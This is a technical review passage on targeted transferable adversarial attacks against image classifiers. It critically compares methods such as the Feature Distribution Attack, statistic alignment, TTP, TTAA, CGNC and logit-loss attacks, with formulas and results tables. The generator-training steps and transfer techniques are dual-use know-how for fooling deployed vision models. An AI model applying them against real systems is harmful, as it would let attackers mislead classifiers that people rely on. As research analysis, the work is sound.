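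The way the researchers chose layers favours the 57.9% result, because they tuned the attack on the same pair of networks. An appendix to *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* describes a greedy search that found the best single layer, then the best partner for it, and so on up to five layers. For a ResNet-50 source, the researchers judged each combination by its success on DenseNet-121, using 200 separate images. They did not repeat the search for the other three networks, where the full attack still did far better than the baseline. An attacker could run the same search on two models of their own.

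The one-layer attack also has lower rates between these two models than in the group's earlier paper: 19.4% instead of 24.3% from ResNet-50, and 20.4% instead of 30.9% from DenseNet-121. The later experiments used a different design for the small classifiers, with convolutional layers and far fewer parameters, and took slightly larger steps. Part of the improvement from extra layers may therefore make up for the lower one-layer rates, although 57.9% is well above all of these rates.

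Another way to strengthen an attack is to use more source models, as Liu and colleagues did. The researchers compared this with using more layers of a single source model, adding up to five networks or five layers. The ensemble attack used momentum on the networks' output layers. With the output term included, the multi-layer attack on one source model outperformed the ensembles in all the pairs they tested. Ensembles tended to improve sharply only when the added network came from the same family as the unseen model, for example when a VGG-19 was added to an ensemble attacking a VGG-16.

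Adding layers from the source model helped more than adding other networks, even though only another network lets the attacker see how a different design responds to the image. This suggests that the source model's middle layers contain information about the class that an attack on its final scores doesn't use. But the ensembles ran for only ten steps, compared with the 100 rounds that Liu and colleagues used, so this comparison probably understates what ensembles can do.

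The multi-layer attack requires training 5,000 small classifiers beforehand, one for each combination of five layers and 1,000 classes. Each classifier trains for 8,000 rounds on batches of 64 images. An attacker interested in only one class needs five classifiers.

Its perturbations are also useful when the attacker can query the unseen model. The researchers used them to guide an attack that estimates that model's gradient from its responses. Targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 70.5% after 100 queries per image and 92.9% after 2,000. With guidance from the ordinary momentum attack instead, it was only 14.9% after 2,000 queries.

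### Matching an image's statistics instead of its layout

In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) returned to using a single target image, but objected to the Activation Attack's use of straight-line distance to compare features. A network's features at a middle layer form a grid, with a list of numbers at each position, and straight-line distance compares each position in one grid with the same position in the other. An image of a cat belongs to the same class whether the cat is on the left or the right, but the Activation Attack uses some of its allowed perturbation trying to match the cat's position in the target image.

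Suppose a grid has two positions with one number at each. If the target image has (1, 0) and the altered image has (0, 1), the distance between them is 1.41, even though they contain the same values in different positions. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so comparing only those statistics shows no difference.

The distance also distorts the choice of target image. The Activation Attack picks the library image with the most distant features, so if the source image shows a cat on the left, it may pick an image of a dog on the right simply because the animals are in different positions.

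Gao and colleagues propose two replacements. Their global alignment computes the mean and variance of each channel (one kind of feature, measured at every position) and penalises the differences between the two images. Their pair-wise alignment treats the lists of numbers at the M positions as a sample, s₁ to s_M for the altered image and t₁ to t_M for the target image, and measures how far apart the samples are with the maximum mean discrepancy:

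$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j)$$

The function k measures how similar two lists are. Every position in one image is compared with every position in the other, so rearranging the positions does not change the result.

The choice of k determines which statistics the attack matches. If k is the product s·t, the formula is the squared distance between the two images' average features. If k is (s·t)², the formula compares the average product of every pair of channels, which reflects how often features occur together at the same spot. For a snowmobile, this might mean metal edges next to snow texture, anywhere in the picture.

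The experiments measured targeted success rates, in percent, on 5,000 ImageNet images with random target classes. Each attack ran for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of about 18.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, output layer | 2.44 | 3.96 | 1.16 |
| Activation Attack | 1.78 | 1.96 | 0.38 |
| Channel averages | 4.40 | 3.10 | 0.34 |
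| Channel means and variances | 4.22 | 3.92 | 0.72 |
| Products of channel pairs | 6.08 | 7.36 | 1.00 |

The Activation Attack does worse here than the momentum attack, so its small advantage on ImageNet in 2019 was not reliable. Matching pairs of channels while ignoring position makes it three to four times as successful from the first two source models. From VGG-19, even the best version does slightly worse than the momentum attack, and VGG-19 was also a poor source for the Feature Distribution Attack.

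In statistic alignment, the means, variances and products all come from one picture, so they do not model the class. They describe how features vary across positions in that picture and contain no information about how one snowmobile differs from another. The library of 20 images per class is used only to choose the picture.

Gao and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the target. For each photograph, they ranked the 1,000 classes by probability and chose the target at a fixed rank. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the channel-pair attack succeeded 37.98% of the time when the target was the second most probable class, 11.2% when it was the hundredth, and 1.74% when it was the last. Even the Activation Attack reached 18.86% on second-ranked targets, more than the channel-pair attack reached on hundredth-ranked ones. The choice of target class can therefore matter more than the choice of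 attack, and results from different papers are comparable only if the targets were about equally hard.

### How much of the gain comes from class information

The attacks can be roughly ordered by how much information about the class they use, from less to more. All the rates below are for random targets, with attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50.

| What the attack moves toward | Where | Budget and steps | Targeted success (%) |
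|---|---|---|---|
| The target's final probability | Output layer | 16, 10 steps | 2.2 |
| One image's features, position by position | Middle layer | 18, 10 steps | 2.6 |
| One image's channel-pair statistics | Late layer | 18, 20 steps | 6.1 |
| A classifier for the class | Middle layer | 16, 10 steps | 18.1 |
| The same, plus feature disruption | Middle layer | 16, 10 steps | 30.9 |
| Classifiers at five layers, feature disruption and the output term | Several layers | 16, 10 steps | 50.1 |

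Better transfer seems to depend on combining a suitable layer with a good description of the class at that layer. When Inkawhich and colleagues trained class classifiers at many depths, including on the final scores, the ones at middle layers produced the attacks that transferred best. The Activation Attack also works at a middle layer but gains almost nothing, so the choice of layer isn't enough by itself.

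The increase from 6.1% to 18.1% is the best available estimate of how much an attack gains from using many target images instead of one. The attack with the class classifier had a slightly smaller budget and half as many steps, so neither difference can explain its lead. But the two attacks worked at different layers, and the classifier also learned from images of the other 999 classes, which the single-image attack never used. The centroid attack that Inkawhich and colleagues proposed in 2019 would help separate these effects, because it would use many target images without contrasting them with other classes.

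Feature disruption uses no class information, yet it accounts for 12.8 of the 28.7 points by which the Feature Distribution Attack beats the momentum attack. In untargeted tests from DenseNet-121, disruption alone was the best attack, slightly ahead of the version that also used a classifier for the original class. Disruption can't choose a target on its own, but it might help any attack that does. An attacker could combine it with the source model's final score for the target and leave out the class classifiers. Neither of the two 2020 papers reports that combination, so some of the success credited to class distributions may not depend on them.

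The ten-step limit on the baselines also inflates the contrast. It only partly explains the momentum attack's poor result, since that attack reached just 2.44% in Gao and colleagues' tests with 20 steps and a slightly larger budget. But other output-layer attacks improve greatly with more steps. In one test in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), an attack that raises the target's raw score, with momentum and input diversity, went from 31.4% after 20 steps to 71.8% after 300.

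## Experiments with generators trained on images of the class

The Feature Distribution Attack and its relatives start from scratch on every photograph. An attacker can instead do most of the computation in advance by training a generator. Training takes tens of thousands of photographs, and images of the target class can guide it. Generators have much higher targeted success rates than the ten-step attacks, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the images of the class rather than from training on so many photographs.

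### Training against a frozen source model

The generator is an image-to-image network. It compresses a photograph into a grid of features, processes the grid, and expands it into an image of the original size. To train the generator, the attacker connects it to a source model whose weights stay fixed.

1. Feed a batch of ordinary photographs to the generator.
2. Limit its output to the perturbation budget.
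3. Run the altered photographs through the source model and compute a loss that falls as the outputs approach the target class.
4. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the source model and update the generator's weights.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

A per-image attack uses the gradient to change pixels, while generator training uses it to change weights shared by all the photographs. A pattern that fools the source model on only one photograph barely affects the average loss, so training favours patterns that work on most photographs. This could improve transfer even if the attacker supplies only the target's label.

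Two earlier generators use only the target class's label, which makes them useful baselines for generators that also use images of the class. GAP (Generative Adversarial Perturbations) uses ordinary cross-entropy, and CDA, which some papers call CD-AP, uses a variant based on how the source model's scores change between the clean and altered image.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, compared running times with Inception-v3 as the source model. A 300-step attack on the target class's final score took about 3.9 seconds per image, and a trained generator took about 0.015 seconds. The generator's time excludes training, which most generators must repeat for each target class.

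### Matching the outputs of real target images

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a generator called TTP. For each target class, the attacker collects about 1,300 photographs of that class from the ImageNet training set, along with 50,000 random photographs to alter.

1. Draw a batch of ordinary photographs and a batch of target photographs.
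2. Make a copy of each ordinary photograph and randomly rotate, crop, flip or recolour it.
3. Run the photographs and their copies through the generator, which outputs complete images with no limit on how much they differ from the originals.
4. Blur each output slightly and clip it to the budget.
5. Run both altered batches and the target photographs through the source model.
6. Add up three losses and update the generator.

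When the source model was trained on ImageNet labels, TTP compares the model's 1,000 class scores, converted to probabilities. An output-layer attack with cross-entropy uses the same layer but pushes the altered image toward 100% "snowmobile", while TTP pushes it toward whatever the source model outputs for real snowmobiles, which might be 90% "snowmobile", 6% "dogsled" and traces of other classes. When the source model was trained without labels, TTP compares learned features instead.

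Let p_i be the probabilities for altered image i, and q_i those for the target photograph paired with it. The main loss over a batch of N pairs is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_i)\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives different values in the two directions, so TTP adds them. For one pair, the sum works out to

$$\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(\log p_{ij} - \log q_{ij})$$

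where j runs over the classes. The logarithms make this loss sensitive to small leftovers of the original class. Suppose an altered dog gets 99% for "snowmobile" and 1% for "dog", while a real snowmobile gets 99.999% and 0.001%. Cross-entropy is then only 0.010, but the two-way divergence is 0.069, so the generator still has a reason to remove the last of the dog.

The second loss applies the same formula to the altered copies. This favours patterns that still work after rotation and recolouring, which may also help them work on another network that processes images differently.

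The third loss, which Naseer and colleagues call neighbourhood similarity matching, compares similarities within each batch. TTP builds one table of the cosine similarities between every altered image and every altered copy, and another of the similarities between every pair of target photographs. It turns each row into probabilities with a softmax, then computes the two-way divergence between the tables.

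### Does averaging over pairs match distributions?

Naseer and colleagues describe the main loss as matching two distributions, but the formula compares images in random pairs. In an invented example, the source model gives half of all snowmobile photographs a 90% probability of "snowmobile" and the other half 70%, with "dogsled" getting the rest. If half of the altered images also produce 90% and half 70%, the distributions match perfectly. But half of the random pairs then combine a 90% image with a 70% one, each with a loss of 0.27, so the average loss is 0.135. If every altered image produces 80% instead, the average loss is only 0.067.

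In general, the expected loss for a given altered image depends on the target photographs only through their average probabilities and average log-probabilities, apart from a constant. The loss is lowest at a single output, which is the same for every altered image, so it pushes them all toward one typical output for the class. It is lower when every altered image gives that output than when their outputs vary as those of real snowmobile photographs do. TTP's main loss is therefore similar to the centroid attack that Inkawhich and colleagues proposed in 2019, except that it works on class probabilities.

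The neighbourhood loss could restore some of the variation. A target photograph always has a similarity of 1 with itself and less with the others, so the tables can't match if all the altered images produce the same output. But cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, and photographs of one class tend to be similar, so the softmax turns each row into nearly equal probabilities. The loss therefore probably encourages variation only weakly. TTP extracts information from many target images, but mostly about a typical member of the class.

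### TTP's results on ten and a hundred classes

The main test used ten target classes, including goose, fire truck and snowmobile. For each class, Naseer and colleagues altered all 49,950 ImageNet validation photographs of other classes, with a perturbation budget of 16. Targeted success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Attack | Images of the target class | VGG-19 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
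|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | No | 0.68 | 2.71 | 3.37 |
| Input diversity | No | 2.08 | 9.06 | 15.47 |
| GAP | No | 15.83 | 47.85 | 71.72 |
| CDA | No | 16.22 | 54.28 | 73.57 |
| TTP | Yes | 45.87 | 68.72 | 81.64 |

TTP beats the momentum attack by 78 points when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but GAP beats it by 68 without any images of the class. Most of the improvement for this pair therefore comes from simply training a generator. Part of it also comes from the momentum attack being a weak baseline, since the 300-step attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests reached 57.78% between the same two architectures.

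TTP leads CDA by 8 points when the source model is ResNet-50, 14 when it is DenseNet-121, and 30 when it is VGG-19. Images of the target class seem to help most when attacks transfer poorly from the source model.

Testing on ten classes may understate TTP's advantage over CDA. Naseer and colleagues also divided ImageNet's classes into 100 groups and picked one target at random from each. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP reached 77.48% and CDA 60.34%, a lead of 17 points, compared with 8 on the ten classes. The lead grew because CDA's result fell by 13 points on the wider set of targets, while TTP's fell little.

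A smaller test can be compared with the attacks of Inkawhich and colleagues because it used the same ten classes and, for each target class, only photographs from the other nine. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, their multi-layer attack succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 53.73% for CDA and 69.60% for TTP. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the rates were 48.3%, 75.68% and 84.42%. CDA, which represents the target class by a label, thus did better than the multi-layer attack, which used classifiers trained on the whole ImageNet training set. Training on many photographs apparently made up for CDA's lack of a description of the class.

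Training a generator against several related models helped further. A generator trained against four ResNets reached 94.39% on DenseNet-121. Naseer and colleagues explain this by comparing two snowmobile generators. The one trained on DenseNet-121 produced patterns that emphasised the vehicle's blades, while the one trained on DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees in the background. Both features are typical of snowmobile photographs, but a generator trained on one network may miss a feature that another network uses.

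Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are. TTP transferred better from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is smaller and weaker and so should be easier to fool.

### Changing only the loss

TTP's lead over GAP and CDA reflects several changes, because TTP also blurs its outputs and trains on transformed copies. Naseer and colleagues therefore added the parts one at a time, using the same generator design and a ResNet-50 as the source model. They tested on a VGG-16 trained on stylised photographs, which is much harder to attack than an ordinary one.

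Using only the main matching loss in place of the older losses more than doubled the targeted success rate. Blurring increased it further, the copies produced another large increase, and the neighbourhood loss added some more. After one pass through the training photographs, the full method outperformed GAP and CDA trained for 20 passes.

The first step in this ablation is the cleanest evidence that matching the outputs of target images helps, because it keeps the generator and source model fixed. But the new loss differs from cross-entropy in its mathematical form as well as in its use of real target images. It doesn't push the target class's probability toward 100%, and it penalises probability left on the original class more heavily. An attacker could get both properties without any target images by matching a fixed set of probabilities, such as 90% for the target and a tiny amount for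 every other class. If this worked as well, the improvement would come from the form of the loss, but the ablation doesn't test it.

The copies matter about as much as the choice of loss. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50, TTP's average on the stylised VGG-16 was 17.8% without the copies and 30.3% with them. On an ordinary VGG-16, it rose from 63.5% to 78.8%. The effect varied greatly between classes. Hippopotamus rose from 43.9% to 94.9% and snowmobile from 41.3% to 70.4%, but grey owl only from 56.5% to 56.7%. The neighbourhood loss also needs the copies, so part of the gain may come from that loss.

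CDA reached 64.58% on an ordinary VGG-19 from the same source, about the same as TTP's 63.5% on VGG-16 without the copies. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it leaves open whether the matching loss would beat a label-only loss on ordinary networks if both generators trained with the same copies.

### Comparing features as well as outputs

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* that class scores don't describe the target class well enough. Their generator, TTAA, keeps TTP's two-way divergence on the source model's outputs and adds a comparison of features at an intermediate layer. They call the frozen source model the label discriminator. The feature discriminator is a network with four convolutional layers, trained to distinguish the features of real target images from those of altered ones.

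Let r_t be the features of a target image, r_a those of an altered image, and D(r) the feature discriminator's estimate of the probability that r came from a real target image. In each round, the discriminator and the generator respectively minimise

$$L_D = -\log D(r_t) - \log\big(1 - D(r_a)\big), \qquad L_{\text{feature}} = -\log D(r_a)$$

The generator also minimises the divergence on the outputs. As the generator improves, the feature discriminator has to find new differences between real and altered features, which the generator then learns to remove.

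The Feature Distribution Attack's classifier is fixed before the attack begins, so unrealistic features can satisfy it. TTAA's discriminator trains on the altered images themselves, so it can learn to reject such features. In theory, the best possible discriminator gives

$$D(r) = \frac{p_t(r)}{p_t(r) + p_a(r)}$$

where p_t and p_a are the densities of target and altered features at r. It can't tell the two apart at all only when the densities are equal everywhere. This part of TTAA therefore does aim at the whole distribution, including its spread, which TTP's pairwise average does not. Real training may stop well short of that, and TTAA still includes the pairwise loss, which pulls the outputs toward a single typical value.

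TTAA's other addition is random perturbation dropping, which erases several squares of the perturbation during training before adding the rest to the photograph. Since any region may disappear, the generator has to spread the target class's features over the whole image. This step uses no information about the class.

TTAA's best-known result is a targeted success rate of 95.13% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121. The TTP paper reports 45.77% for the same pair. Both experiments use a perturbation budget of 16, about 1,300 images per target class and 50,000 training photographs from ImageNet. However, TTAA's test covers only three classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog) instead of ten, and alters 10,000 photographs for each instead of 49,950. The choice of classes probably doesn't explain the difference, because all three are among TTP's ten and TTP did worse on them than on the full set.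 From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, it averaged 68.2% on those three and 78.8% on all ten.

Wang and colleagues also ran the older attacks on their own data, which gives a fairer comparison. The row for the fine-tuned source model gives results for Zhu and colleagues' per-image attack. Rates are in percent.

| Attack | VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 to ResNet-50 | VGG-19 to SqueezeNet | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 |
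|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 34.96 | 25.41 | 2.44 | 70.93 | 50.05 |
| TTP | 41.24 | 28.76 | 14.18 | 78.64 | 62.81 |
| Fine-tuned source model | 87.70 | 74.04 | 74.96 | 84.66 | 79.46 |
| TTAA | 95.13 | 79.24 | 31.68 | 90.49 | 81.68 |

TTAA beats TTP on every pair of models in the table, by 54 points on the best-known pair and by 12 from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Its lead over the fine-tuned source model is much smaller, and on SqueezeNet, a compact network unlike the others, it trails the fine-tuned model by 43 points. The description of the class at one layer of VGG-19 may not carry over well to such a different design.

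The 95.13% result also looks fragile, because it drops to 39.12%, slightly below TTP's, when the generator trains on paintings. Wang and colleagues chose the feature layer after comparing success rates on the unseen models. This favours TTAA, because a real attacker couldn't make that comparison on the model under attack.

In the ablation, the output loss alone did worst, adding the feature loss improved results significantly, and dropping parts of the perturbation improved them further. This order supports the claim that features contribute something beyond class scores. But the chart's scale ends at 80%, so it probably shows the experiment with paintings, not how much each component contributed to the 95.13%.

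### One generator for many classes

TTP and TTAA need a separate generator for every target class, or 1,000 for all of ImageNet. Yang and colleagues' method, C-GSP, trains one generator for many classes. The attacker represents the target class as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the class's position. A small network converts this to a shorter vector, and the generator attaches a copy of that vector to every position in its grid of image features. The loss is cross-entropy with a randomly chosen target label for each photograph, so C-GSP uses no separate set of target images.

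In TTP, real images of the target class determine the loss. In C-GSP, the vector only specifies which class to produce, and the generator has to learn what the class looks like from the source model's gradient. Even so, it learns patterns that resemble the class. Yang and colleagues trained the generator with Inception-v3 as the source model, then scaled up 1,000 of its perturbations and presented them to other models without the underlying photographs. The target class received an average probability of 0.46 from DenseNet-201 and 0.44 from Inception-v4, compared with averages below 0.01 for perturbations from the momentum attack.

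A single generator can handle only a limited number of classes. To cover all 1,000, Yang and colleagues trained 20 generators for 50 classes each, grouping dissimilar classes together because similar ones interfered with each other. With random targets and Inception-v3 as the source model, the generators averaged a 29.1% success rate over six unseen networks, compared with 2.5% for the best per-image attack tested.

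*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the one-hot vector with text. Its generator, CGNC, uses CLIP to turn a phrase such as "a photo of a snowmobile" into 512 numbers. CGNC compresses these to 16 numbers and attaches them to the image features. It also uses the full 512 in cross-attention layers, so that the text can influence each part of the image as the generator builds the perturbation. The loss is still cross-entropy on the label. An attacker can then fine-tune the generator for a single class while randomly masking parts of the perturbation.

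A more recent generator, TGAF, gives the class description a spatial layout. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* that describing a class with a list of numbers loses details such as the pointer on a barometer. They give the class name and a short description to Stable Diffusion 2, a model that generates images from text, and take the compressed image it produces before the final decoding step. This is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, which the attacker computes once per class and stores. The generator combines the grid with the photograph's features. Training again uses cross-entropy as the loss and masks random blocks of the perturbation.

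All these generators were tested on the same eight target classes with a budget of 16. The table's percentages are averages over six unseen networks, calculated from the papers' separate results. The C-GSP and CGNC papers each include a test of TTP.

| Generator | Class information it uses | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Label | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| TTP, in C-GSP's paper | Target images | 46.0 | Not reported |
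| TTP, in CGNC's paper | Target images | 31.1 | 60.1 |
| C-GSP | Label | 51.1 | 47.0 |
| CGNC | Label and text | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| CGNC, fine-tuned for each class | Label and text | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| TGAF | Label and generated image features | 68.9 | 64.3 |

Training on target images does not reliably improve a generator. TTP beats CDA by 19 points when the source model is ResNet-152, but in the same paper it trails CDA by 14 points when the source is Inception-v3. The two tests of TTP from Inception-v3 also differ by 15 points, so training details can matter as much as the method. The fine-tuned CGNC outperforms TTP from both sources without a set of target images, although CLIP had already learned about these classes from captioned images.

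The advantage of text over a label is smaller than the CGNC paper suggests. Fang and colleagues report average gains over C-GSP of 10.1 points for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 and 17.9 points for those from ResNet-152. But their C-GSP results on two of the networks are lower than those Yang and colleagues originally reported. With the original results, the gains are 1.7 and 11.4 points. The abstract highlights a gain of 21.46 points for attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, but the C-GSP figure used to calculate it is identical to the one Yang and colleagues report for DenseNet-201.

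CGNC's own ablation is a better test. Fang and colleagues removed the cross-attention layers and compared CLIP text with one-hot labels in the same generator. The text raised average targeted success on four unseen networks from 57.4% to 59.2%. Adding cross-attention raised it to 65.4%, but that step changes both the network and how it uses the text. The study did not test cross-attention with one-hot labels, which would show how much the text itself contributes. Even the one-hot version did 10 percentage points better than C-GSP on these four networks, so much of CGNC's advantage must come from other changes in design or training.

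TGAF beats CGNC by 16.1 points with Inception-v3 as the source model and by 5.9 with ResNet-152. When Liu and colleagues replaced TGAF's image-like grid with CLIP's text vector and kept the rest of the method, the average fell by 6.3 and 4.3 points, so a spatial description does seem to help. But with Inception-v3, replacing their masking method with CGNC's lowered the average by 9.2 points, more than removing the grid did. Masking carries no information about the class. Like the dropping in TTAA, it forces the generator to repeat the target's features across the image, so that an unseen model can detect them in whichever regions it is most sensitive to.

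The 2026 version of Liu and colleagues' paper omits the test with CLIP vectors but adds results on transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. When transferred from Inception-v3, TGAF reached 42.61% on a Swin transformer, compared with 28.16% for CGNC and 21.48% for C-GSP. From ResNet-152, TGAF led CGNC by only 2 points on the same network. The 2026 version also includes the Everywhere attack, which alters each image separately without a generator. On the six networks in the table above, Everywhere averaged 54.7% from ResNet-152, ahead of C-GSP and within 4 points of CGNC, and 42.4% from Inception-v3, behind both.

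## Experiments that withhold images of the target class

TTP and the Feature Distribution Attack, which both rely on images of the target class, outperformed momentum attacks that use only its label, but most of the gap disappeared when later experiments gave label-only attacks more computation and better settings. The momentum attacks in the earlier comparisons ran for only ten or twenty steps, with few other improvements.

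### Stopping too early

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), a different group from the one behind M3D, argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that researchers had been stopping targeted attacks before they converged. Researchers had given them the same limit as untargeted attacks, usually 20 steps or fewer. Untargeted attacks level off after a few steps, but targeted attacks keep improving for hundreds, and a real attacker has no reason to stop at 20.

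They also blame the loss. If z_j is the source model's raw score for class j and p_t is the probability of the target class, then cross-entropy and its gradient are

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t$$

At a probability of 0.9, the gradient has a size of 0.1, and at 0.999 it has a size of 0.001. The source model soon becomes almost certain of the target, and after that the attack has little left to follow. Zhao, Liu and Larson therefore drop the softmax and raise the target's raw score directly:

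$$L_{logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

This gradient never shrinks, however confident the source model is.

The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, though. The standard momentum formula divides each gradient by its size, which should cancel the effect. What remains is a difference in direction. Written out in full, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$\nabla L_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

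where q_j is class j's share of the probability that the target doesn't have. Cross-entropy thus uses part of the perturbation budget to push down the target's closest rivals on the source model, which may not be its closest rivals on another network. An appendix by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. Another loss that works on raw scores but also suppresses rivals, the C&W loss, transferred consistently worse than the logit loss.

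The main test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition, each with an assigned target class, and a perturbation budget of 16. Every attack combined momentum, random resizing, and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image. Targeted success rates are in percent.

| Loss and number of steps | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
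|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 20 | 26.9 | 17.3 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Cross-entropy, 300 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Logit, 20 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 17.2 | 3.3 |
| Logit, 100 | 63.3 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| Logit, 300 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 43.7 | 11.2 |

For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss has a success rate 2 points higher than cross-entropy after 20 steps and 30 points higher after 300. Increasing the steps from 20 to 300 adds 16 points to the rate with cross-entropy and 44 with the logit loss.

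Early stopping explains less of the poor baseline results in early work on class distributions than the paper suggests. Even at 20 steps, cross-entropy reached 26.9% on this pair, while the momentum attack that Gao and colleagues ran for 20 steps reached 3.96%. The images and budgets differed slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from random resizing. When Zhao and colleagues tested the techniques separately, resizing alone produced substantial targeted success, while momentum or smoothing alone produced hardly any.

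The logit loss also helps most with difficult targets. When the target was the class that the source model ranked second, cross-entropy did slightly better, with a success rate of 89.9% compared with 83.8%. When the target was the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, the logit loss reached 52.8% and cross-entropy 25.1%. However, the logit loss does not make up for a poor source model. With Inception-v3 as the source, its success rate on other networks never exceeded 5.3%, even with 300 steps.

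### The logit attack against TTP and the Feature Distribution Attack

Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack with TTP on TTP's ten target classes. Both attacks used the same source models, either one ResNet-50 or four ResNets of different depths.

| Budget and attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Four ResNets to DenseNet-121 | Four ResNets to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
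| 16, TTP | 79.6 | 78.6 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| 16, logit | 75.9 | 72.5 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| 8, TTP | 37.5 | 46.7 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| 8, logit | 44.5 | 46.8 | 92.6 | 87.0 |

Naseer and colleagues reported that TTP beat the momentum attack by 78 points when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Against a label-only attack run for enough steps, TTP leads by 3.7 points, and with four source models it trails by 6.5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a generator learns less from additional networks because the target images already teach it what the class looks like. They also think that TTP suffers more from a smaller perturbation budget because it depends on drawing recognisable parts of the target, which requires larger changes to the image. That may be right, but they don't mention retraining the generators for a budget of 8, and generators trained for 16 would be at a disadvantage.

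The comparison with the Feature Distribution Attack is weaker. Its code was not available, so Zhao and colleagues could reproduce only one published test, in which the attack starts from random noise and has no limit on the size of the perturbation. The multi-layer version had a success rate of 65.8% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. With the same number of steps, cross-entropy reached 69.3% and the logit loss 84.1%. These simple attacks appear to have used random resizing, which might have helped the Feature Distribution Attack too.

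### Class information in a classifier's weights

The logit attack uses no photograph of a snowmobile, but it does use a network that has seen about 1,300 of them. The last layer of that network shows where the information went. It computes the snowmobile score as z_t = w_t · h(x) + b_t, where h(x) is the list of features just before the output, w_t holds one weight per feature and b_t is a constant. With cross-entropy, each training photograph changes the weights by

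$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[y=t] - p_t)\,h(x)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for a photograph of a snowmobile and 0 for any other. Training on a snowmobile photograph adds its features to w_t, while training on any other photograph subtracts that photograph's features in proportion to how strongly the network predicted "snowmobile".

Apart from its random starting values, w_t after training is therefore a weighted sum of the features of all the training photographs, computed at different stages of training. An attacker who raises z_t moves the image's features in the direction of that sum. This is close to the centroid attack that Inkawhich and colleagues proposed, but the sum also includes the contrast with other classes. So w_t already contains much of what an attacker would learn from snowmobile pictures.

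Zhao and colleagues generated perturbations without using any photographs, by running the logit attack for 300 steps on a uniform grey image, once for each of the 1,000 classes. They then added each perturbation to 1,000 unrelated photographs and tested them on the same network that had produced the perturbation. On average, VGG-16 assigned the intended class to 65.9% of the photographs, ResNet-50 to 22.8%, DenseNet-121 to 21.8% and Inception-v3 to 4.7%.

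In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Zeng, Cui and colleagues repeated this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and increased the contrast of the resulting patterns for viewing. A chickadee is visible in the pattern for "chickadee".

Class patterns were easiest to extract from VGG-16, yet attacks built on it transferred poorly to other models. Its weights evidently contain plenty of information about each class, but much of it is in a form that only VGG-16 responds to.

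### Getting more out of the input image

If the source model already contains the class information, the attacker must extract the part that other networks share. Several recent attacks try to do this by making the task harder while they optimise the perturbation.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, noticed that a perturbation computed for one photograph often works when added to others. With DenseNet-121 as the source model, the kind of attack that transfers better between networks also produced perturbations that worked on more photographs. A generator gets this property by training on thousands of photographs. Self-universality, their attack, tries to get it from one. At each step, it crops a random region of the photograph, enlarges the crop to full size and adds the same perturbation to both. It then lowers

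$$J(x+\delta, y^*) + J(x_c+\delta, y^*) - \lambda \cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(x_c+\delta)\big)$$

where x_c is the enlarged crop and f_l gives the features at an intermediate layer. Both versions must receive the target label, and their features must be similar. Since the two versions share little besides the perturbation, this forces the perturbation's features to outweigh those of the photograph.

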